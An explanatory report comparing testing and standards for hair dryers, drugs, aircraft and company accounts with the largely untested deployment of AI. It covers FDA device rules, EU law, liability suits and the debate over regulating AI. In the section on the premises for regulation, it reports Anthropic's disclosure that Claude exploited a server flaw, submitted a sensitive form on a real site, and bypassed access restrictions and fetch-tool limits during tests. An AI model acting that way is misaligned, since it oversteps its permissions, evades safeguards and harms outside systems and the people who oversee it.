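# Testing and Standards for Deployed AI Compared with Other Regulated Products

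## How regulated products are tested before and after sale

Assurance means gathering and communicating evidence that a system does what its maker claims and meets stated requirements. Makers of drugs, aircraft and electrical goods routinely produce such evidence before they sell their products, and listed companies produce it for their accounts. Someone other than the maker often does the checking. Public authorities continue to monitor products and accounts after their release and can order a correction if a product proves dangerous or accounts prove false.

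Most artificial intelligence (AI) has come into use without an arrangement of this sort. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, concluded that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. The size of that gap depends on the product, because the older arrangements vary a good deal. In the United States, officials must review a new drug before it goes on sale, but not a hair dryer.

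### Tests, standards and assessors

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the word "assurance" to accountancy and divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Measuring requires a test method, a written procedure that specifies what is measured, how, and with what uncertainty, so that two laboratories get comparable results. Evaluating requires something to compare the measurement with, usually a standard. A standard is a published document of agreed requirements or methods, normally written by consensus within a recognised standards body. The guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

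Product standards can specify performance or design. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, illustrates the difference with a water pipe. A performance standard states the pressure that the pipe must withstand and how to test a sample, and leaves the maker free to choose the material. A design standard might require copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it performs. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible. They also warn that a standard for a coffee pot's cord gives no confidence in its heating element.

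A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 9001, on quality management, is among the most widely used. A firm can hold an ISO 9001 certificate and still sell a kettle that leaks, because the certificate doesn't cover how well the firm's products perform.

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard, by testing, inspection, audit or certification. It is first-party assessment if the maker does it, second-party if the customer does, and third-party if a body independent of both does. Test results are evidence that someone must still review before stating that the product meets the requirements. Carnahan and Phelps call this statement a supplier's declaration of conformity when the maker issues it; when an independent body issues it, it is certification. They say a declaration is the usual choice where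 failure would do little harm, penalties for selling bad products are adequate, or the authorities can effectively remove such products from the market.

Certification requires people to trust the certifier rather than the maker. Assessors are therefore usually accredited, meaning that an authorised body has formally recognised them as competent and impartial. International standards exist for each level, including ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17065 for product certifiers and ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies. Accreditation bodies are at the top of this chain and declare their own compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, provides some further check.

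### A hair dryer from design to recall

Many hair dryers heat air by blowing it over bare, live wires, and people use them next to sinks and bathtubs. If a plugged-in dryer falls into water, current can flow through anyone holding it or reaching in to retrieve it. A circuit interrupter, usually inside a large block-shaped plug, detects the stray current and cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

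In the United States, the requirement to fit one comes from UL 859, a safety standard for household grooming appliances. It is published by UL Standards & Engagement, one of three organisations that emerged in 2022 from Underwriters Laboratories, a safety-testing body founded in 1894. The publisher's *Safety Standards* describes how standards are developed. Anyone may propose a new standard or a change to an existing one. After an optional 14-day preliminary review, a technical committee votes over one to two months. The committee for hair dryers has members from manufacturing, retail, government and universities, among other fields. Outsiders may comment but not vote. If the proposal receives negative votes or comments, it goes back to the members with the replies and any changes so that they can reconsider. Publication follows once the committee reaches consensus. UL Standards & Engagement's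 *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) states that the process must meet the American National Standards Institute's due-process requirements.

UL first required immersion protection from October 1987, and only for dryers with the switch off. From January 1991 the protection had to work with the switch on as well. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), a rule from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, gives the reported electrocutions from dryers in contact with water:

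| Period | Protection that UL 859 required | Reported deaths | Deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | Switch off (from October 1987) | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | Switch off or on | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | Switch off or on; most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

The standard was probably not the only reason deaths fell. UL Standards & Engagement's *Standards for Hair Dryers Put Safety Measures in Place to Prevent Electrocution* notes that the national electrical code had required protective outlets in new and renovated bathrooms since 1975, and those outlets would have saved some of the same people. But bathrooms are renovated gradually, and deaths fell steeply after each change to UL 859, so better wiring alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

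With a design in hand, the maker can take a sample to a testing laboratory such as UL Solutions, Intertek or CSA. OSHA's *Certification of Workplace Products by Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories* (2010), a bulletin from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes the usual sequence:

1. The laboratory tests a sample or prototype against the standard.
2. If the sample passes, the laboratory inspects the factory to see whether production units will match it.
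3. The laboratory issues a certificate and lets the maker put the laboratory's mark on every unit.
4. Inspectors return to the factory periodically to confirm that the product coming off the line is still identical to the one that passed.

Approval applies to the product as tested, so a later repair or modification that changes its features or design voids the approval until a laboratory examines the product again.

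OSHA also checks the laboratories. Its *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants* explains that an applicant to become a nationally recognized testing laboratory (NRTL) must be completely independent of the makers, sellers and users of the products it certifies. OSHA staff review the application and generally visit the site. The agency then publishes a preliminary finding, takes comments for 30 days and announces a decision. OSHA recognizes each laboratory for particular test standards, audits it regularly and requires it to renew its recognition every five years.

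The legal duty behind this system is narrow. OSHA requires employers to use approved equipment at work, but it has no authority over manufacturers or over dryers in private homes. Yet the CPSC estimated that more than 95% of the roughly 23 million hand-supported dryers sold each year complied with the UL standards. Three suppliers, all listed as compliant, made about 92% of sales. Commercial pressure partly explains this compliance. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies will choose to pay for certification if buyers avoid products that lack it.

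The threat of a recall also helped. In November 2002 the CPSC's compliance director wrote to makers and importers that staff regarded any consumer hair dryer without immersion protection as defective. There were 30 recalls for this defect between 1991 and the drafting of the 2011 rule, which declared such dryers a "substantial product hazard". Congress had allowed the agency to do this only if the missing feature was easy to see and a voluntary standard covering it had already reduced injuries and attracted substantial compliance. The rule therefore relied on a private standard that most of the industry already followed.

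American law does not require hair dryer makers to test or certify their products under this rule, according to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*. But a manufacturer who fails to report the hazard of a missing interrupter faces civil and possibly criminal penalties. The CPSC can also order the maker, distributor or retailer to offer a repair, replacement or refund, and the authorities must turn back non-compliant imports.

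CPSC's *Empower Brands Recalls Remington Hair Dryers* (2025) is a recent example of the last stage. It covers about 56,300 dryers without immersion protection, sold for $25 to $32 through the online marketplaces of Walmart, Target and Amazon between March 2024 and June 2025. To get a refund, an owner had to send in a photograph of the dryer with its cord cut in half. Nobody had reported an injury, but the dryers stayed on sale for over a year even though the fault is visible from the plug and the industry had known how to prevent it for decades.

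CPSC's *Guang Zhou Recalls Wantefully Hair Dryer Brushes* (2026) announced the recall of about 2,295 more units that September because they lacked the same device and could overheat. The agency needs staff to find such products, but Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* describes former staff's fear that it was weaker than ever after more than a year of cuts. CPSC regained a quorum of commissioners only on September 8, 2026, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

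### The same dryer in Europe

European law regulates the dryer's manufacturer directly but requires no outside check. The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Low Voltage Directive, sets safety objectives for electrical equipment. Before sale, the manufacturer assesses the dryer, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. By signing, it takes legal responsibility for compliance. For some riskier kinds of product, EU law requires a check by a notified body, a third-party assessor designated by a member state, but the Low Voltage Directive never does. According to its recitals, this is because the manufacturer knows the design and production process in detail and so is best placed to assess them (European Union, 2014).

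The directive's safety objectives are general, and harmonised standards give manufacturers specific ways to meet them. These are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A manufacturer that takes another route must show with its own evidence that the product is safe enough.

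Where no harmonised standard exists, the directive also has authorities fall back on the safety provisions of international standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). If there are none, authorities use the national standards of the country of manufacture, provided they are equally protective. Many international standards cover household appliances. More than 90 members from 28 countries attended a single meeting of the responsible IEC committee in Copenhagen, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Collaborating With IEC to Develop International Standards for Household Appliances* (2023).

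Self-declaration would be weak without later checks. Brundage and colleagues stress that market-surveillance authorities spot-check products and can order recalls or fines, and that retailers and insurers ask for the paperwork. The rules governing this system may change soon. In June 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described a planned "European product act", under which the Commission would review its general laws on standards, conformity and market surveillance together.

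### Drugs, aircraft and company accounts

Drug regulation relies mostly on testing before sale. A company cannot market a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Human trials normally run in three phases. The first mainly tests safety and dose in a small group. The second studies the drug's effects and side effects in patients with the disease. The third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

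The company and FDA staff agree on an "end point", an outcome suited to the disease that counts as success. Surrogate end points can speed this up, according to the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI regulation. For example, a trial may measure whether a tumour shrinks, which takes less time than waiting to see whether the cancer goes into remission. The FDA weighs benefit against risk rather than applying a single pass mark like the one for dryers, so it can accept worse side effects in a drug for a worse disease. The company carries the burden of proof throughout.

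After approving a drug, the FDA collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and drug companies, and searches electronic health records for patterns. The AI Now Institute judges the agency markedly weaker at this stage than before approval. A company has a strong incentive to cooperate while it needs the FDA's consent to sell a drug, and less incentive afterwards. The agency keeps some leverage because it can impose large fines and withdraw approval, and because most drug companies will later seek approval for another product.

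In aviation, regulators certify the design, the production and each aircraft separately. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for a design after reviewing analyses and tests. A production certificate then confirms that the manufacturer can reliably build to that design, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before it flies. Brundage and colleagues list further safeguards, including simulator and flight tests with human operators, government-funded safety research and mandatory reporting of accidents and major incidents. Reporting matters a great deal because crashes are rare and a near-miss may be the only warning. The FAA also delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, an arrangement that failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

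Checking comes closest to a market in the case of company accounts, because a listed company must hire and pay a private outside firm to audit them. The auditor examines confidential records, tests whether the accounts follow the accounting standards, and publishes an opinion. Public bodies supervise the auditors. After the collapse of the energy company Enron, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to set auditing standards and inspect audit firms, under the authority of the securities regulator. The counterpart of a recall is a restatement, in which the company withdraws its figures and issues corrected ones. Brundage and colleagues describe a lasting "expectations gap" between the public, who take a clean audit to mean that there is no fraud, and auditors, whose mandate is more modest.

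### How the duties arose

The United States made drug safety testing a legal requirement in 1938 because a medicine had killed more than 100 people the year before. A company had dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, and no law had required it to test the mixture for safety. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe and elsewhere prescribed between 1957 and 1961, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The FDA had never approved it for sale, but the scandal led Congress to tighten the law in 1962. Companies then had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, although the scandal had been about safety.

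In aviation, by contrast, leaders of the young industry championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some certification compulsory. Brundage and colleagues recount that these leaders believed aircraft would not reach their commercial potential unless the federal government raised safety standards, since passengers had to be willing to board. The government later tightened the rules considerably, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing all 128 people on board.

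Brundage and colleagues read this history as a warning that strict oversight tends to come only after a catastrophe. The drug cases support this, and the hair dryer case partly does, since UL rewrote its standard when about sixteen people a year were dying. The 1926 Act is the exception, because an industry that expected to lose customers over safety asked for regulation before it had to.

### Five questions to ask of any system of product assurance

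Product assurance has five parts, and a country can have some of them without the others. One can check for each with a question:

1. Is there an agreed test? A written method should exist that two competent laboratories could apply to the same product with comparable results. A maker's private test, however thorough, does not count until others can repeat it.
2. Is there a standard with pass criteria? A test yields a measurement, and someone has to have settled beforehand which results are good enough. A management-system standard leaves this open.
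3. Are there competent assessors with access? Accreditation or official recognition can establish competence. Access means whatever the job needs: a sample and a factory visit for a dryer, trial data for a drug, the ledgers for a set of accounts.
4. Is there a legal duty or a strong incentive? The duty may fall on the maker, as in Europe, or on an employer who buys the product, as under OSHA. Retailers, insurers and wary customers can also supply the pressure, though usually with some makers left out.
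5. Does anyone monitor the product after sale, and can they correct what they find? Collecting incident reports is half of this. The other half is a body with the power and the staff to order a fix, a refund or a withdrawal.

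## Which deployed AI systems must be tested by law

Product law in the United States and the European Union mostly regulates products by their intended use rather than by the technology inside them. A language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, may therefore legally require an outside check in one product and no test in another, even if both products run identical software. Many of the most widely used AI systems require no test because their makers don't sell them for a particular purpose.

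### One model in three products

Suppose three companies license the same model, which can handle images as well as text. One builds software that examines chest X-rays and drafts a report suggesting a diagnosis. Another runs a general chatbot, which people ask about their headaches as well as their homework. A recruitment firm uses the model to rank job applicants for employers. The main requirements are:

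| Product | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray software | The maker submits evidence to the FDA before sale | The maker evaluates the clinical evidence and a notified body checks its work before sale |
| General chatbot | No required test of its health answers | No required test of its health answers |
| Applicant ranking | No federal test before use | The employer assesses the risks to applicants' data and rights before use |

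The X-ray software is a medical device in the United States because it analyses a medical image to help diagnose disease. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A novel product with no such predecessor can take the De Novo route, which requires evidence of the product's own safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval. The maker runs or commissions the tests, and the FDA or, for some devices, an FDA-accredited third party reviews the results. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 437 of the 903 devices it studied were eligible for third-party review.

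MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which produces new text or images. The agency had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review without authorising a product, to two features that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports.

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher. A notified body must examine the maker's quality system and technical documentation before the maker can affix the CE marking. The maker must also carry out a clinical evaluation, but this can sometimes rely on existing data about an equivalent device rather than a new trial.

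None of this applies to the chatbot. Commercial chatbots are outside the FDA's authority, and the maker can release a new version without showing anyone how often its medical answers are wrong. The maker may well run its own medical tests, but it chooses the questions and the pass mark. The EU does not require medical testing either, as long as the maker does not give the chatbot a medical purpose. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for large-scale risks, but these do not include bad advice about a headache.

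American federal law regulates the ranking tool mainly through the courts and does not require the employer to test it. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applicants can challenge a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, such as people of a particular race or sex, and the employer must then show that the method is job-related. New York City, however, requires an independent bias audit. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the employer to assess high-risk uses of personal data before they begin, but the employer does this itself and need not measure how well the tool picks candidates. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of a recruitment tool will also have to check its own product before selling it.

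### How intended use makes software a medical device

American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The EU definition also depends on intended purpose, which authorities judge from the label, the instructions and the maker's promotional material. A company can therefore move a product into or out of regulation by changing what it claims about the product.

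FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance revised on January 6, shows how fine the distinction can be. An app that tracks sleep and exercise may claim that, as part of a healthy lifestyle, this "may help living well with anxiety". If the company claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the app is no longer a wellness product. The FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with the rules. The revised text extends this to some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. Readings that mimic clinical values need validation, which can come from the manufacturer's own testing. The FDA cautions that a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

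A separate policy covers software that advises doctors and other health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on January 29, explains an exemption that Congress created in 2016. Software is outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and continuous glucose readings.
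2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options to that person.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA reads the third condition as excluding software that gives one specific answer rather than a set of options. But in its 2026 guidance, the agency adds that it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can apply to software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA still treats it as a regulated device, because a doctor would have little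 time to check its reasoning.

The maker of the X-ray product may need no FDA authorisation if the model uses a radiologist's written findings to propose a diagnosis for the radiologist to review. The maker does need authorisation if the model analyses the X-ray itself, even though the diagnosis and the risk to the patient if it is wrong could be the same.

The guidance also states that software that makes recommendations to patients, rather than professionals, meets the definition of a device. A general chatbot appears to do this when someone describes a headache and asks what to take. The main reason it is not regulated as a device is that its maker does not market it for diagnosis or treatment, even though many people use it that way. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University cited a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported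 using one for mental health. He added that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported.

European law has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice to doctors. In its 2017 *Snitem* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect harmful drug interactions. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts, an old and fairly simple kind of program, among its examples of software that is not a device.

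The FDA issued the January 6 revisions without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call unusual for changes of this size in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. On the same day, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026). Such guidance does not bind companies or the agency, but companies use it to decide whether to seek authorisation at all.

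### Regulated devices with little clinical testing

A product can go through FDA review without being tested on patients. A 510(k) clearance relies on a product's similarity to an earlier device, which may itself have reached the market by resembling a still earlier one. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), whose title states its main finding, criticizes these chains for passing down gaps in evidence. For example, a maker may have shown that its software finds nodules on stored scans without showing that patients live longer or avoid needless surgery as a result.

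*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event, the study found 182 events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

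The researchers also checked whether FDA summaries reported any clinical validation, either on existing patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early, though they say this needs further study. They propose that the FDA require prospective testing, or issue clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirmatory data.

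Later work makes the link between recalls and missing validation less certain. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But they also found that 12.1% of products combining software with a physical device were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for hardware and other features, they estimated a typical device's chance of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, with heavily overlapping uncertainty ranges. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so their result may partly reflect differences in hardware.

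Recalls are also an imperfect measure of whether a device works. A doctor may never learn that a diagnostic suggestion was wrong, and Lee and colleagues left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls. Reported studies may also give little detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found clinical performance studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, but details of the study's design for only four of those 13.

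Some regulated products can be sold without prior review. The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data from real use while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The pilot may yield better evidence than a laboratory test, but the first patients receive the therapy before the FDA has reviewed it.

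Re-examination after each change is practical for a hair dryer but harder for an AI model, which developers may want to change every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) addresses this problem for AI devices. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time, testing them itself with methods the agency has agreed to in advance. The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and has placed it on the lower-priority "B-list" of its guidance agenda.

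Generative AI makes prior testing harder still, because a model can receive almost any question and answer it in many ways. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it says is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the document. One idea in the FDA's paper is to assess such devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, through exams, supervision and public reporting. Another would let a model's developer file confidential information about it with the FDA, which the agency could use to review devices that other companies build on the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model, and that the device maker would still have to show that its device is safe and effective.

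The FDA received more than 500 comments on generative AI medical devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported grading risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted developers to be accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools.

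The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA would then rely more on its oversight after sale, which the AI Now Institute judged markedly weaker than its oversight before sale. Recall data give this concern some support. Of the 182 recall events Lee and colleagues counted, 108 remained unresolved when their study ended, 20 of them after more than three years.

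### Liability after harm

Liability law lets injured people claim compensation from whoever is responsible. The prospect of a claim gives a company a reason to test its product, but liability law does not set the test or prevent the first injury.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the company was careless. The damage can include medically recognised psychological harm, which matters for chatbots.

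Someone injured by an AI system may have no way of finding out what went wrong. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company fails to do so. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. This second presumption helps a patient harmed by X-ray software that failed to meet the medical device rules. It helps someone harmed by a general chatbot less, because few such requirements apply to chatbots.

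In another respect, the directive is harder for chatbot makers to avoid than medical device law. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use as well as its intended purpose, and people foreseeably ask chatbots about their health. The directive's recitals also state that a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. A disclaimer saying that a chatbot is not a doctor may therefore keep the chatbot out of medical device regulation without protecting its maker from a liability claim.

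In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy sued after he killed himself following months of conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including one against Google as an alleged supplier of a component. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

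The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California made similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn users. Such cases can force a company to disclose what it knew and what it tested. But they are brought after someone has died, and a ruling that a chatbot can be a product doesn't settle how safe it has to be.

A rejected job applicant gets little help from product liability. Under the recitals of the EU directive, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability, so the applicant must turn to equality or data protection law. American applicants have also relied on discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that an age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants, could proceed on behalf of applicants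 aged 40 and over. A claim like this may lead to the first outside examination of a tool that employers have used for years.

### What product law does not reach

Several kinds of AI are largely or wholly outside these rules:

- Information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product because it had printed harmful health advice, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The revised directive still excludes information from its definition of a product. Lawyers can therefore argue over whether a chatbot's bad advice is a fault in the software or merely wrong information.
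- Free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. The EU directive exempts it, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for the result.
- Military and national security systems. The EU AI Act excludes AI that serves only these purposes, and ordinary consumer product rules were not written for it.
- Models that a developer uses only inside its own company. Product rules generally take effect when a company sells a product or puts it into service, so a developer can use a new model to write code or run experiments without triggering them. California requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not prescribe a test that the model must pass.

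## Whether AI should be held to the same standard as other products

A gap in the law is only worth closing if something goes wrong because of it. Nobody tests spreadsheets or novels before sale, and few people think anyone should. The case for testing AI more like drugs, aircraft or electrical goods rests on five premises:

1. People use AI where failure is costly.
2. Buyers and users cannot judge its safety for themselves.
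3. Makers have reasons to test too little.
4. Independent checking has reduced such problems in other industries.
5. The features that made checking work in those industries carry over to AI.

Holding AI to "the same standard" as other products could mean applying identical rules, such as requiring FDA approval for every new model. It could also mean requiring equal rigour in proportion to risk. Under the second reading, an AI system that could do as much damage as a drug would need equally strong evidence, but developers and assessors could gather it in whatever way suits AI.

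### Who makes the argument

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case, and they limit it to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models and systems at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They want private auditors, under public supervision, to examine both the models and how developers secure them, use them internally and make safety decisions. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could gain business from such audits, including the AI evaluator Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

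AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) is more cautious. The institute thinks approval before sale may be the most powerful point at which to regulate, but it calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

Max Tegmark wants an agency like the FDA to regulate AI. He is an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. He would sort AI into four classes by risk. Translation software would pass easily, while a system that excels at designing proteins or DNA would face much closer scrutiny. The company would have to supply the evidence, and experts with no financial stake would weigh benefits against harms. He expects that no company could yet make a convincing case for superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks.

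### Is AI less regulated than a sandwich?

Tegmark's best-known argument compares AI regulation with food regulation. In a late 2025 debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he said the United States had "more regulations on sandwiches than superintelligence". Times Union's *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about New York, where a food cart's owner needs a licence, a food safety course and a health department inspection before selling anything.

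The comparison is accurate if it is about permission to start. A restaurant needs an inspection before it opens, but no American authority has to approve a general chatbot before its release. Ball objected that many binding rules already apply to frontier AI. Tegmark replied that none of them prevents a launch, although companies may be liable afterwards.

X-ray software needs FDA authorisation, employers who use ranking tools are subject to discrimination law, and California requires disclosures from the largest developers. Tegmark was therefore wrong about AI in general when he called it "the only industry that is completely unregulated right now" in a CNBC interview quoted by MIT News. *Why is AI so unregulated*, a post on the blog World Spirit Sock Puppet, repeats the sandwich line and suggests that regulating the movement of numbers on computers feels unnatural to most people. One reader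 replied that banking now happens largely online and is still among the most regulated parts of the economy.

The comparison also gives little support to drug-style approval. A food inspector examines the kitchen and doesn't run a trial of each new sandwich. Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even the FDA mostly inspects food and generally does not decide which foods may go on sale. An AI developer held to a restaurant's standard would let an inspector see how it works and would expect return visits. That is closer to the audits Brundage and colleagues propose than to Tegmark's agency.

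### How well the first four premises hold up

The lawsuits over chatbots and the recalls of AI medical devices already show that some AI failures are costly. Systems that act on websites and computers create further risks, including to people who never chose to use them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude, the company's AI model:

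- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the July disclosure concerned several models that had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment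 connected to the internet. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

All of these incidents occurred in tests or in Anthropic's own use, so they don't measure how often failures occur for customers. But they show that a model with web access can affect outsiders even before its release. The public knows about the October cases because Anthropic chose to publish them, which is relevant to the second premise.

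Buyers of AI systems know much less about them than the makers do. Even groups representing hospitals said so, in comments to the FDA reported by Vaidya. Hospitals have an interest in passing on responsibility, but they also employ more experts than almost any other buyer. Many of the people affected by AI systems don't buy them. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the "users" who procure a system from the "subjects" on whom they use it, such as job applicants.

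Publishing more information would only partly help. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' public reports rarely give enough detail to tell exactly how they ran a test, whether its results apply more widely, or whether they softened a bad finding. Some details should stay secret because they could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. An outsider could therefore help by reviewing the confidential evidence and publishing a conclusion.

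On the third premise, Brundage and colleagues argue that developers compete on speed and market position while also deciding whether their own products are too risky to release. Safety staff may come under pressure to narrow a test or approve a product early. Careful companies also have to compete with careless ones that can make the same safety claims without paying for the work behind them. Tegmark estimates that leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, and says that drug companies spend far more on safety and clinical trials. His figure is rough. The law requires drug companies to run those trials, which is part of his point. Ball is more optimistic, and thinks the leading laboratories would probably run any test that enough credible people supported, even without a law. That may be true of companies with reputations to protect, but it is less likely to be true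 of AI companies that resemble the importers who sold dryers without a circuit interrupter.

The fourth premise is supported by many historical cases but few measurements. Deaths from hair dryers fell steeply after UL changed its standard, but a new design requirement and independent testing both contributed, and the figures don't show how much each did. Brundage and colleagues rely on case histories, some of them discouraging, such as auditors' failure to catch the frauds at Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. They also warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. The early evidence from AI is modest but favourable. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

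Independent checking can also produce knowledge that nobody would otherwise pay for. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

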